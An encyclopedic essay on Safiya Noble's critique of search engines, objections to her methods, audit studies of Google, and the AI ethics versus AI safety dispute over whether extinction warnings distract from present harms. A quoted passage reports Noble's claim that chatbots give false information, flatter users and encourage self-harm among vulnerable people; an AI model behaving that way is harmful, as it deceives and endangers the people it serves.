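# Criticisms of Safiya Umoja Noble's work and the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

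## Noble's account of search engines and the argument that AI doom distracts

Safiya Umoja Noble is a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who studies the internet and its effects on race and gender. In her best-known book, *Algorithms of Oppression: How Search Engines Reinforce Racism* (2018), she argues that commercial search engines, especially Google, circulate racist and sexist portrayals of people and make them seem like neutral information. Critics of the book doubt that her evidence supports such broad conclusions. Noble is also one of many people in a dispute over whether warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity draw attention, money and regulation away from the harms that AI systems already cause.

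### The search for "black girls" and the book that came of it

Noble studied sociology at Fresno State, worked in advertising and marketing for more than a decade, and then went to the University of Illinois for a doctorate in library and information science. Her work in advertising and her doctoral studies both shaped the book. Advertising had taught her to see Google as an advertising tool. According to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), she thought "They're up to something" when, as a doctoral student in 2009, she watched the company bring giant scanning machines into libraries for its Google Books project.

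Noble began studying search engines after she looked for activities for her daughter and nieces, typed "black girls" into Google, and got racist pornography. In late 2025, she described her 2011 searches on the education podcast My Robot Teacher. She took the racial and ethnic categories of the US census, made them plural, and paired them with "boys", "girls", "men" and "women". By her account, about 80 percent of the first page of results for "black girls" was pornography. Searches for Latina and Asian girls also returned pornography, though she had not typed "sex" or "porn". "White girls" returned white dresses because the engine matched "white" as a colour. She completed her dissertation, *Searching for Black Girls: Old Traditions in New Media*, in 2012, and New York University Press published the book in February 2018. By then, Google had changed its results for "black girls".

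Noble's argument starts from the premise that a search engine's customers are the advertisers who pay for it, not its users. She told My Robot Teacher that a search company reliably checks how it represents Procter & Gamble, but that nobody there checks how it represents Black women, whom the industry does not see as a normal part of its business.

The next step in the argument is that advertisers shape what a search engine returns, as do people with the skill and budget to optimize their pages to rank higher. A pornography business has good reason to do that work for a phrase like "black girls", while a girls' reading club lacks the budget and the know-how.

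Most searches are for simple things, and the results are good. In *The Questions For AI*, an interview by Wakelee-Lynch that *LMU Magazine* published around a symposium of December 2025, Noble explained that this reliability leads people to expect equally good answers to harder and more consequential questions. So when the first page of results for "black girls" is mostly pornography, users may take it as a fair picture of the world, and the results give an old stereotype the authority of a reference work. Noble traces the stereotype to slavery. Once the transatlantic trade became illegal, slaveholders could replenish their labour force only through children born to enslaved women, and the image of Black women as naturally hypersexual helped to excuse the practice.

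Noble calls the outcome algorithmic oppression. In her view, this discrimination is part of how commercial information systems normally work, not an occasional error. When the ACLU of Florida asked her whether image results showing a Black couple for the search "gorilla" were just a glitch, she replied, "These platforms are encoded with racism." Google usually argued that the people who make web pages and the people who search are responsible for what appears. Noble answers in the book that the company already overrides its own ranking when it sells advertisers the top places on the page, so it could also step in over slurs and degrading images.

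The book goes well beyond that one search. In one chapter, Noble searches for "black on white crimes", finds that the results lead to white supremacist material, and argues that such material helped to drive Dylann Roof, who murdered nine people in a Black church in Charleston in 2015. In another, she uses the Library of Congress subject heading "illegal aliens" to show that librarians' catalogues also reflect values. Her methodological critics mainly question whether case studies like these can support a claim about search engines in general.

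Noble told My Robot Teacher that if she could rewrite parts of the book, she would be more explicit that "we cannot de-bias technology". In her view, every system is biased in some direction, and she is interested in which direction. She had applied this idea to AI by 2020, when she and M. L. Bui wrote a piece on the "Limits, Failings, and Ethics of Fairness", which UCLA's *Safiya U. Noble* page lists among her publications.

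Noble's remedies are political and institutional. She wants federal regulators, including the Federal Trade Commission, to act on what search companies show and on their monopoly over information. She also wants public alternatives to commercial search, and compares the difference between the two to that between public and corporate broadcasting. She imagines this as a job for librarians, who already have professional standards for organizing knowledge. Finally, she wants technology companies to hire people with graduate degrees in ethnic studies, gender studies and the social sciences, though she rejects the idea that bias will disappear once more women and minorities become software engineers.

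The book made her prominent. She received a MacArthur Fellowship in 2021 (MacArthur Foundation, *Safiya Noble*), and in 2022 she became the first winner of the NAACP-Archewell Digital Civil Rights Award (Social Science Bites podcast, 2024).

### Two camps and one sentence about extinction

Noble's subject places her in AI ethics, the research and advocacy centred on harms from AI systems in use, including discrimination, surveillance and harms to workers. AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at keeping increasingly capable AI systems from causing large-scale harm, including harm from humans losing control of them. People in AI safety often speak of catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on a very large scale. Its extreme case is existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its prospects.

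The two camps had disagreed for years, but their dispute became a public quarrel in May 2023. Early that month Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, appeared on the front page of *The New York Times* warning about the technology. Later in the month the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including Hinton and heads of companies selling AI, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement did not mention bias, surveillance or working conditions.

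Hinton's history with Timnit Gebru made the dispute worse. Gebru had co-led Google's Ethical AI group while Hinton also worked at the company. She lost her job there in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, the systems that chatbots run on. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. When CNN asked Hinton about her concerns in 2023, he replied that they "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines that outthink people and take over. He told Rolling Stone India that he stood by this, and added that discrimination is happening now and needs urgent attention. He also said he had stayed silent about Gebru's departure because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and another former Google employee, told Fast Company that his warnings were a "redemption tour" by someone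 who "didn't really show up" when Gebru and others were taking risks.

### What Noble has said about existential risk

In four interviews given between July 2023 and late 2025, Noble never says that existential risk is a distraction, and she does not discuss human extinction through AI.

The earliest interview, with Ailsa Chang of NPR, dates from 19 July 2023, seven weeks after the extinction statement, and its transcript appears as WYSO's *How AI could perpetuate racism, sexism and other biases in society* (2023). In it, Noble uses the phrase "the most life or death dimensions of AI" to refer to criminal courts. When judges decide on bail and sentences, they use software that predicts who will reoffend. Noble explains that if the software draws on arrest records by neighbourhood, it rates a person from a heavily policed district as riskier than a person from Beverly Hills, whatever either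 has done. She asks for "a very robust digital civil rights agenda" and for checks before products reach the market, so that they don't have to be recalled after doing harm.

Rolling Stone's August 2023 feature profiles Noble, Gebru and three others. Its reporter mocks the "AI Doomers" and closes with things that "they all want us to know", including that language models will not become sentient and that the problems are "here now". These are the reporter's words, whereas Noble's own quotations are about Google, its book-scanning project, her search for "black girls" and the night Gebru announced her firing. The feature also reports that Noble wrote to Gebru that night, that the two became friends, and that Noble joined the advisory committee of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. These ties do not show that she shares each of Gebru's arguments.

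By late 2025 Noble was describing AI as a present danger. She told Wakelee-Lynch that chatbots are "some of the most dangerous products that we have in the marketplace" because they give false information, flatter users, encourage self-harm among children and vulnerable people, and damage social relationships. She also pointed to the Kenyan workers who clean training data, the miners who dig coltan for hardware, the energy use and the copying of copyrighted work. She described AI as a human rights issue and expected resistance through lawsuits and from consumers, workers and families.

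Noble came closest to the subject in two remarks on My Robot Teacher. She compared some AI research to the Manhattan Project, as science whose makers take no responsibility for what it does to the public, and mentioned that her children worry about nuclear weapons. She also said that language models can learn only from what has already happened, while people create and change, and that this reminds her "that the machines are not smarter than us". That belief is a reason to doubt a machine takeover, but Noble did not draw that conclusion, and her comparison with the bomb, if anything, supports the opposite view.

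Noble may have given a fuller statement in *Is A.I. Going to Murder Us?* (Harriot, 2026), an episode the journalist Michael Harriot released to paying subscribers on 9 September 2026. In the public blurb, Harriot asks whether AI is a bigger threat than capitalism, white supremacy or authoritarianism, and writes that, according to his guest, "we might not have to choose." The phrasing is Harriot's, and the free text does not quote Noble.

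### The distraction argument, claim by claim

People who argue that AI doom distracts do not all mean the same thing. They make four independent claims: that talk of extinction uses up attention, that it skews regulation, that it serves the companies that engage in it, and that it treats a danger as serious only once privileged people are exposed to it.

Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and the linguist Emily Bender made the distraction argument in Scientific American in August 2023. They objected to the evidence as much as to the topic. They wrote that "AI doomers" were citing "junk science" to direct the world's attention to "the fantasy of all-powerful machines possibly going rogue and destroying humanity". Their examples were a Microsoft paper that found "sparks" of general intelligence in the model GPT-4, and OpenAI's own reports that the model could solve problems absent from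 its training data. OpenAI would not disclose that data, so nobody outside the company could test the claim.

Present harms, by contrast, had been documented. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had published a study with Gebru in which commercial face-analysis software misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7 percent of the time and white men 0.8 percent of the time. In 2020 Detroit police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a facial recognition error, and Buolamwini raised his case with President Biden in 2023. "People's lives are at stake, but not because of some super intelligent system," she told Rolling Stone India, blaming overreliance on technical systems. She did not say in that interview that concern about superintelligence takes anything away from people like Williams, a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

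The list of neglected harms has since grown. According to the summary of Lennard's column *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), the choice between apocalypse and redemption "asks us to ignore data centers and AI war machines". Gebru still raised bias in *Deep Unlearning* (2026), an August Democracy Now! interview about her new book, arguing that the internet text used to train AI "represents hegemonic views" and is overwhelmingly Western and male.

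Lawmakers who fear a future superintelligence may write rules for that and leave today's products alone, or they may let the companies write the rules, since only the companies seem to understand the threat. Hanna and Bender were already addressing policymakers in 2023, in a Scientific American article with a subheading about the need for regulation built on "grounded science that investigates real harms, not glorified press releases about existential risks".

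Gebru now leads with this claim. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she described "regulatory capture", in which an industry controls the rules meant to control it. She argued that Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei advertise their systems as superintelligent when they should be answering for faulty and unreliable products, and that they lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that courts will not hold them liable under existing laws. Goodman's *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026) reports that two days before the interview, Musk, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives signed voluntary safety standards at the White House with President Trump. Companies had also made voluntary, nonbinding commitments to Biden in July 2023 while, according to *Time*, OpenAI was lobbying to weaken the European Union's AI law. Both episodes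 show that companies prefer soft rules, but they do not by themselves show that fear of extinction helped companies get them.

Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's AI ethics team until Musk's takeover, argued in 2023 that warnings of AI doom serve the companies building the technology. She paraphrased their position as saying that it could kill everyone and that "the only people skilled to address this work are us", and she called that position "insane".

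Gebru made the same argument, with more emphasis on money, in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), a November 2026 episode of Gil Duran's podcast. She finds it confusing that the same men promise utopia and threaten apocalypse, and she reads a "coded message" in this: if "the good guys, the vanguards of humanity" control the machine, utopia follows; if anyone else does, everybody dies. She tied the recent rise in such talk to defence contracts and to the stock-market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic were then planning. She also rejects the premise outright, saying that "magical machine gods don't exist." Her argument depends heavily on that rejection, because a company can profit even from a true warning.

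Whittaker's argument, reproduced in the blog post *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, is a moral one about whose harm counts. She said that low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe already live with threats that AI makes worse. Waiting for a threat that also reaches "the most privileged person in the entire world", she argued, implies that harm to everyone else does not matter until then. She added that people may not say this out loud, but that it is implicit in the structure of the argument. Her objection would still apply if attention to extinction had taken no money or news coverage away from present harms.

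Chowdhury told Rolling Stone India that the people most worried about extinction are wealthy enough, white enough or male enough to escape structural inequality, so they look elsewhere for the world's biggest problem. Gebru told Duran much the same about billionaires. She recalled asking Musk in 2015 why he feared AI more than climate change. He answered that climate change would not kill every human and AI could, a standard that excludes any disaster the rich can survive.

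## Objections to the methods of "Algorithms of Oppression", and Noble's answers

In early February 2018, shortly before the book came out, Noble shared its Amazon page on Twitter. In the blurb on that page, the publisher invited readers to search Google for "black girls" and said "Big Booty" and other sexual terms would probably come up, while a search for "white girls" would give very different results. Alexander Magoun, a historian at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), tried both searches.

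Andrew Ferguson's column *In Search of Black and White* (2018) lists Magoun's search results. The first page for "black girls" had links to Black Girls Code, which teaches girls to program, the website Black Girls Rock!, articles in The Root and The Guardian, and two videos, one of dancing and one of a fight. The first page for "white girls" was all about *White Girl*, a 2016 film about a woman who tries to sell a kilo of cocaine. Magoun posted from the IEEE History Center's account that the searches "don't quite match" Noble's thesis.

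Noble replied that "search results are dynamic" and that her thesis did not rest on comparing two results, and she asked Magoun whether he had read the book. He said he was responding to the Amazon description. Other academics then called him a racist and a sexist, and some wanted him fired. He apologized from the same account for his remarks on a book "which I have not read", and Noble accepted. IEEE later deleted the exchange, including the apology, as unauthorized. Noble told Gizmodo (2018) that the episode "symbolizes how research by scholars who are women of color is often dismissed".

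Ferguson thought that Magoun had done nothing worse than casually test a claim that Noble herself was circulating, which he wrote people would have called a "fact check" in other circumstances. He is right about the blurb, which was in the present tense and asked readers to try the search. But the blurb was out of date. In a passage of the book that Time reprinted, Noble writes that Google changed its results for "black girls" to some degree about five months after she wrote about them for *Bitch* magazine in 2012. Magoun's search therefore agreed with the book and could not refute a claim about what Google returned in 2011.

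But if, as Noble answers, results change so much that one person's search on one day cannot refute her, such a search cannot establish very much either.

### Three objections from a sympathetic reader

The geographer Ryan Burns made a more careful case the following year in the journal *Antipode*, where Noble replied to him. Their exchange is easier to follow with an example of her evidence. In *Google Search* (2013), Noble analysed a single page of results for "black girls", captured on 18 September 2011. Five of the first ten results sexualized Black girls, three were blogs about the social or cultural life of Black women and girls, and one was for a British band of white men called Black Girls. All the advertisements beside them were pornographic or hypersexual. (The 80 percent she recalled in 2025 is higher, perhaps because she was counting the advertisements too.) She then clicked through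 to the top result and the top advertisement, and interpreted them against the history of stereotypes about Black women. This method is called close reading, and it involves interpreting a text or image in depth without measuring a large sample.

Burns, in *Book Review Symposium* (2019), objected that readers of the book "never see an algorithm itself", only screenshots of what algorithms produced. Google often runs several versions of its software at once to test them, and links them together, so nobody outside the company can tell which part caused a given result. Burns granted that Noble distinguishes ordinary search results from Google's advertising system and from the tricks people use to push their pages up the rankings. But he thought she later lumped all three together as "the algorithm".

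In *Author's reply*, Noble argued that a media scholar can interpret a Beyoncé video without explaining how the camera works, and that nobody considers the interpretation unreliable because of "insufficient aperture interrogation". She said she was studying the algorithm as a relation of power, and not only as code, which companies keep secret anyway. She conceded that she had cut the detailed methods chapters when she turned her dissertation into a book, that she may not have explained herself as clearly as she had hoped, and that someone could have counted racist and sexist results computationally. But she doubted that counting would have made her argument about commercial search any clearer.

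The analogy is limited because close reading can show that a page of results degrades Black girls and repeats an old stereotype, but not what caused those results to appear. Algorithmic oppression is partly a claim about that cause. In 2013 Noble had been more cautious, writing that she could not see Google's algorithm and was therefore calling attention to its output.

Aymar Jean Christian (2019), in a review titled *Safiya Umoja Noble, Algorithms of Oppression*, defended the method on different grounds. He called it autoethnography, meaning research that uses the researcher's own experience as evidence, and pointed out that Noble checked that her results weren't a fluke by also searching for white, Asian, Latina and American Indian girls. He found the case convincing, though he thought the book sometimes raised more questions than it could address.

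Burns's second objection was that the results might depend on who was searching. Google holds data on people's past searches, location and likely demographics, and Burns could not tell how much that data had shaped what Noble saw. Noble's reply in *Antipode* did not really address whether another person would have seen the same results. She questioned the idea, which Burns had taken from the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, that algorithms are meaningless until someone pairs them with a database. She wrote that search algorithms are designed to surface whatever people will click on.

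The third objection was that the web was racist before Google ranked it, so a search engine might merely reveal that racism. Burns added that he did not mean to excuse Google. Noble had heard a cruder version in 2010, when a senior scholar at a conference told her, "Maybe Black women just do more porn, because the algorithm can't be racist."

Noble replied to Burns that Google does not mirror society: "it is only feeding us a slice, a racist and sexist slice". She said that this slice reflects the pornography industry's view of the world, and that search companies profited from it until it became a political liability. She also argued that even if Google did mirror a racist society, it would be irresponsible to reproduce and amplify that racism in the media, and that a majority's clicks can impose a degrading image on a minority too small to counter them.

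Only the first of those replies is a testable factual claim. The second is about what a search engine should do for people, and would hold even if Google's results matched the web exactly. It helps explain why Burns, after all three objections, reached "a very similar conclusion to Noble", that search should be a public resource under democratic control.

### What it would take to separate the causes

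Suppose someone searches for "black girls" today and five of the ten results are pornographic. The cause could be the searcher's data, the pages available on the web, or the way Google ranks them. An algorithm audit, a study that sends controlled and repeated queries to a system, would have to distinguish between these causes.

To test for personalization, an auditor creates two accounts that differ in only one respect, such as a browsing history typical of Black or of white Americans. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) explains how to control for other differences. The auditor must search from both accounts at the same moment, because Google constantly updates its index of the web. Both searches must reach the same data centre and come from neighbouring internet addresses. The auditor must also wait at least 11 minutes after any earlier search,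 because a search can affect Google's results for the next one for about ten minutes.

Even then, identical accounts can get different results because Google experiments on its users. So the auditor duplicates one of the accounts to measure how much results differ by chance. Suppose the duplicates share nine of their ten results. If the accounts with different histories also share nine, browsing history made no measurable difference. If they share only six, history probably accounts for about three of the four differences.

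Ranking is harder to separate from web content. The auditor keeps the searcher the same and compares Google's results with the pool of pages it could have chosen from. Suppose 1,000 pages reasonably match "black girls". If 500 of them are pornographic, five pornographic results out of ten are in proportion. If only 100 are, Google's ranking has made pornography five times as prominent as it is in the pool. Nobody outside Google can see the pool, but sending the same query to a rival search engine at the same time gives a partial check, because the rival ranks the same web differently. The auditor should count advertisements separately, since companies pay for their placement.

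Data also cannot settle which baseline search results should be compared with. Counting each page once shows what exists online, while weighting pages by how many people visit them shows what people click on, which probably includes more pornography. Noble rejects the second baseline as a standard even if it is accurate.

Noble's 2011 screenshot fixed the query and the date but controlled for little else. Her comparison searches help somewhat, because if the same person gets pornography for "black girls" and dresses for "white girls", that person's data is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But the searches don't show whether the difference began with Google or with the web. Some researchers use a looser definition of an audit, however, and *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a systematic review of the field, counts Noble's search as one.

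### Who is searching matters less than Burns supposed

Hannák and colleagues first published their study in 2013 and later extended it. They recruited 200 Google users in the United States, ran the same 80 searches from each person's browser, and compared the results with those of fresh accounts searching at the same time. After allowing for noise, 11.7 percent of results differed because of personalization. Most of these differences came from location, as when users in different places saw different branches of a shop. Results near the top of the page varied less than those at the bottom.

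They then built artificial accounts to find out which traits mattered. Some accounts spent 30 days imitating white, Black, Asian or Hispanic Americans by visiting sites popular with each group, or by searching for those sites and clicking on them. Each day they also ran 120 test queries. Google's results did not measurably change with ethnicity, gender, age, income or education. Only logging in and the computer's location made a difference.

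This answer to Burns's second objection is better than Noble's, but it is incomplete because the researchers collected their data in late 2012 and early 2013, and their test queries covered subjects such as gadgets, politics and health but included no searches for racial groups. Studies also disagree. *You can't see what you can't see* (2019) describes research on academic searches in which only 53 percent of results appeared in both personalized and unpersonalized search. That research used Tor, which hides a searcher's location, so location may account for some of the difference.

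Noble was partly wrong about personalization. She wrote in her 2013 article that Google had not yet launched its personalization tools when she ran her search in 2011. According to Hannák and colleagues, Google had been personalizing results for everyone since 2009, with or without an account. But she was about right when she wrote in the same article that results were "generally quite similar" from one user to the next.

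### Mirror or slice

Evidence on the third objection is more mixed. The Markup (2020), an investigative news site, tested Google's Keyword Planner, which suggests search terms for advertisers to buy, in July 2020. Entering "Black girls" produced 435 suggestions, and Google's filter flagged 203 of them as "adult ideas". Many of the others would also have led to pornography. Suggestions for Latina and Asian girls, and for boys of the same groups, were also mostly pornographic. "White girls" and "White boys" produced no suggestions.

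Google said that its filter had failed and blocked such terms. It did not explain the empty results for white children. LaToya Shambo, who runs the marketing firm Black Girl Digital, told The Markup that Google's results reflected what was on the internet, because pornography companies had made more content for the phrase than anyone writing for young Black women had. Noble replied that there were many Black communities online and that search engines "didn't quite seem to sync up with that".

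Shambo's explanation accounts for the 435 suggestions but does not easily explain why there were none for "White girls". Pornography with white performers is plentiful, so a tool that simply reflected the web should have returned some. Perhaps someone at Google had blocked those terms and not the others, which would be a decision by the company (or an oversight) and not a property of the web. But the tool was for advertisers, and its suggestions are not evidence of what ordinary users saw. By then, a normal search for "Black girls" returned nonprofit groups.

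*Foreign beauties want to meet you* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2022) is the closest thing to a large-scale repeat of Noble's work. Urman and Makhortykh combined 242 national, ethnic, regional and religious terms with seven words such as "women", "men" and "girls" to make 1,694 queries. They sent every query to Google through servers in Washington and Dublin on nine days in July and August 2020, and shuffled the order each day.

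More than 80 percent of the queries that regularly attracted advertisements were about women. Over 90 percent of the advertisements were for dating or "mail-order bride" sites, mainly offering women from Asia, Eastern Europe and Latin America. Nearly all the queries with the most advertisements were less popular than random queries with none, so advertisers were not just buying the most popular searches. Ordinary search results also sexualized women more than men.

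Noble's broad finding held up nine years later in an audit that used a real sample. Two details fit her account less well. "Black" had few sexual associations in the 2020 results, where the differences were between nationalities rather than ethnic groups. The audit also found only weak support for her view that advertising money helps decide the ordinary rankings. In the American data, sites that advertised made up 2.9 percent of ordinary results for queries with advertisements and 2.3 percent for queries without them. In the Irish data there was no significant difference.

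Urman and Makhortykh say they cannot determine with their method whether Google reflects existing stereotypes or distorts them further. But they support Noble by arguing that sexualized pages can hardly be the only ones Google has for a query as broad as "Ukrainian women", and that the change in results for "Black girls" shows the company can choose others. That seems right to me, but Google's ability to change a ranking does not show that the earlier ranking misrepresented the web.

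Other researchers have tried comparing search results with facts outside the web. *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI* (2021) describes a study that compared Google's images of various occupations with American employment statistics. The images tended to exaggerate the gender imbalance in jobs stereotyped as male or female. Google's results therefore misrepresented the workforce, though they may still have accurately reflected the pictures people put online. There is no equivalent statistic for checking the results of a search for "black girls".

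Google's AI Overviews, the written answers it now places above many results, change the argument somewhat. In August 2026, Tangermann and Christian (2026) followed up a Reddit user's complaint in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*. When they searched for "I'm alone with an African", the overview included advice to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call emergency services if they felt unsafe. They got similar advice about an Indian. The evidence is again screenshots, which do not show how often this happens. The words "I'm alone with" might trigger a safety warning by themselves, and someone would have to run the search repeatedly with every nationality to find out.

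But Google cannot as easily blame other people's pages for a paragraph its own system wrote. The company also controls when such paragraphs appear. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), which examined 1,508 queries on pregnancy and baby care, found that Google sometimes generated an overview and then hid it from the user. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found overviews on 64.7 percent of queries phrased as questions, but much less often on politically sensitive subjects, which suggests undisclosed editorial decisions. Noble has argued since the book that Google intervenes when it wants to, and these findings support her claim.

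### Did a search help to cause the Charleston murders?

The chapter on Dylann Roof makes the book's most serious claim of harm. According to Christian's review, the chapter says that Roof's own search motivated him to attack the church. In *Antipode*, Noble described her purpose more modestly, as explaining "what's at stake when disinformation is profitable click-bait for a platform".

The chapter cannot supply the evidence needed for the stronger version, that the results caused the murders. Noble's search does not record the page Roof saw, since results change, as she said in her answer to Magoun. Even if Roof dated his change of mind to that search, he chose the words, and he may already have been looking for confirmation. Many other people must have searched for something similar without killing anyone. The claim also requires some reason to think that Roof would not have committed the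 murders if Google had shown him, for example, statistics showing that most crime takes place within racial groups.

Research on what people see and choose in search gives some support to the sceptical reading. For *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), a preprint of a paper *Nature* published in 2023, Robertson, Green and colleagues asked volunteers to install a browser extension that saved the results Google showed them. It captured 105,327 pages from 276 people around the 2018 American elections, and 227,659 pages from 459 people in 2020. The researchers scored news sites from −1, for sites only Democrats shared, to 1, for sites only Republicans shared, and compared strong Republicans with strong Democrats.

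| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News that Google showed them | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News that they clicked on from Google | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news that they visited online | 0.206 | 0.134 |

People chose more partisan news than Google showed them. Unreliable news sites appeared on about 2 percent of the average participant's results pages in 2018 and under 1 percent in 2020. Robertson and colleagues concluded that people encountered partisan and unreliable news mainly through their own choices, not Google's ranking.

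That weakens the general claim that Google leads ordinary people toward extremism, but it doesn't clear Google in Roof's case. The study covered news sites several years after his search, and an average can hide a few queries with terrible results. What people typed also affected the politics of the news they were shown, and Noble's complaint is that someone who types in a racist premise may get pages that confirm it and none that question it. Robertson and colleagues also mention laboratory experiments in which biased rankings appeared to shift people's political opinions. Such results could plausibly make a person's views worse, but that is far from enough to explain why Roof murdered nine people.

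## How people worried about catastrophic risk reply

Nobody seems to have replied to Noble herself, who has not made the distraction argument in her interviews. The replies address people who have made it, or the argument in general. The mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, answers Gebru, her co-author Émile Torres, and Whittaker, who called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". The philosopher Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, answers a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Even if all these replies succeed, they do not refute Noble's account of search engines.

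### Competing for attention

The simplest reply is that AI can harm people now and also kill everyone later. Many of the people Lovely (2024) interviewed for *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, an essay in the socialist magazine Jacobin, made this point. They often compared AI with climate change, and asked whether work on long-term warming distracts anyone from oil spills and air pollution.

The comparison with climate change is weaker than it looks. Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, mostly rejects the distraction argument, but he points out that nearly everyone who worries about present environmental damage also worries about climate change, so hardly anyone is left to complain that one distracts from the other. In AI, many people care about present harms and think extinction is a fantasy. Two problems can also compete for news coverage,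 so one could distract from the other even if both are real.

Häggström considers the total attention that AI safety and AI ethics receive. If that total is fixed, AI ethics loses whatever AI safety gains. But alarm about AI safety may draw new attention to the two fields together, and some of that may reach AI ethics. AI ethics gains attention only if the total grows by more than attention to AI safety does.

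Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories a month on the dangers of AI, 20 about extinction and 80 about present harms, and then adds 30 about extinction. If the total stays at 100, stories about present harms fall to 50, and the two topics are substitutes. If the new interest raises the total to 140, they rise to 90, and the topics are complements.

Whether attention to catastrophic risk displaces attention to immediate harms probably depends on the setting. A newspaper can make room for both by cutting sports coverage, but a legislature has only so many sitting days, and a summit has one agenda. These limits are the ethics side's best answer here. Even *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues*, a post that lists retorts to the charge, concedes that people have only so much attention for AI. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract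 from its immediate harms*, found that headlines about catastrophe did not make people less worried about immediate harms, but readers can take on new worries more easily than legislatures can find more time.

Some people who fear extinction suspect that the complaint is really about status, and that critics resist the warnings because accepting them would mean admitting that the people who gave them were right and giving those people more influence over other AI issues. Lovely's reporting offers some support, since Deborah Raji, who studies discriminatory AI systems, told him that much of the animosity arises because "one side has just way more money and power than the other side."

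But critics can have better reasons than pride to resent that power. Lovely also reports that Altman credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularized the idea that AI could kill everyone, with a "critical" role in the decision to start OpenAI. Someone who thinks the warnings are false and helped launch a leading AI company has good reason to oppose the people giving them.

### Remedies that serve both sides

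A stronger reply is that the two sets of worries have the same causes. Developers train modern AI systems on data instead of writing their rules by hand, and nobody fully understands how the resulting systems work. A bank that cannot explain why its model rejects Black applicants has a problem much like that of a laboratory that cannot tell whether its model will obey orders. Häggström quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote in 2022 that nobody in either camp was getting what they wanted because the leading companies "do not know how to control their AIs".

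If the causes overlap, some remedies should too. An essay in TIME argues that independent audits, which have already exposed bias in facial recognition, could also catch a system escaping human control. Lovely's example is legal protection for whistleblowers. Both Gebru and GovAI, a research centre whose staff work on risks from advanced AI, have called for it.

Both camps are also small compared with the industry. Lovely cites an estimate that AI safety start-ups and nonprofits received $144 million in 2022, while lobbying on AI in the United States cost roughly $94 million in the first three months of 2023. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, he concludes that the quarrel hides a more important divide, between people trying to make AI more profitable and people trying to make it more human. He has since written *Obsolete*, whose subtitle presents it as a guide to stopping the industry's "race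 to replace us". Jacobin reviewed the book in *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026).

Audits could serve both camps, but that depends on which models the rules cover. Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to share safety test results only for models that were probably larger than any yet trained, so the requirement mainly served people worried about future systems. It did nothing for someone denied a loan because of a current model. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, called such thresholds a "massive carveout". GovAI's Markus Anderljung told Lovely that he wanted some rules for current models too, but that rules for systems nobody had built yet were "a lot more politically viable".

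Häggström still wants the camps to unite against accelerationists, who fear that regulation will slow AI down. Torres instead groups AI safety with the accelerationists, because both grew out of the same techno-optimist movements, and expects safety advocates to join the race to build AI as soon as they believe they can control it. Häggström rejects this, but he grants that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic pay "at least lip service" to safety while racing ahead. People who have watched that happen may not trust safety advocates as allies just because both camps support the same remedies.

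### The argument, premise by premise

The most systematic reply is *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues. Most of them are philosophers, and Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The paper reconstructs a single distraction argument from versions by Gebru, the *Nature* editorial and others, without claiming that any one person holds all of it.

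The reconstructed argument has two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, gives more influence to executives who want to regulate themselves, focuses companies on future risks, and directs laws at future AI. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from real harms that AI causes today. Together the premises entail that it does distract from those harms, so anyone who rejects this conclusion must reject at least one premise.

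For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw anything away from present harms.

| Supposed effect | Does it occur? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. ChatGPT explains both the money and the fear | Not shown. Money could go to both problems |
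| Executives dominate policy debate and ask for self-regulation | Partly. Academics and politicians are prominent too | Probably not. Executives were already powerful | It could, but industries without doomsday talk do the same |
| Companies steer debate towards future risks | Limited evidence. Google's chief executive called its image generator's biased outputs "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline for testing | Doubtful. OpenAI allegedly tried to stop staff from reporting risks at all | Somewhat, if companies also play down present harms |
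| Politicians write laws for future AI | Mostly not. California passed laws on deepfakes | Doubtful. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

Their case is strongest on investment. ChatGPT's success gave investors an obvious reason to spend more and also gave people a new reason to worry.

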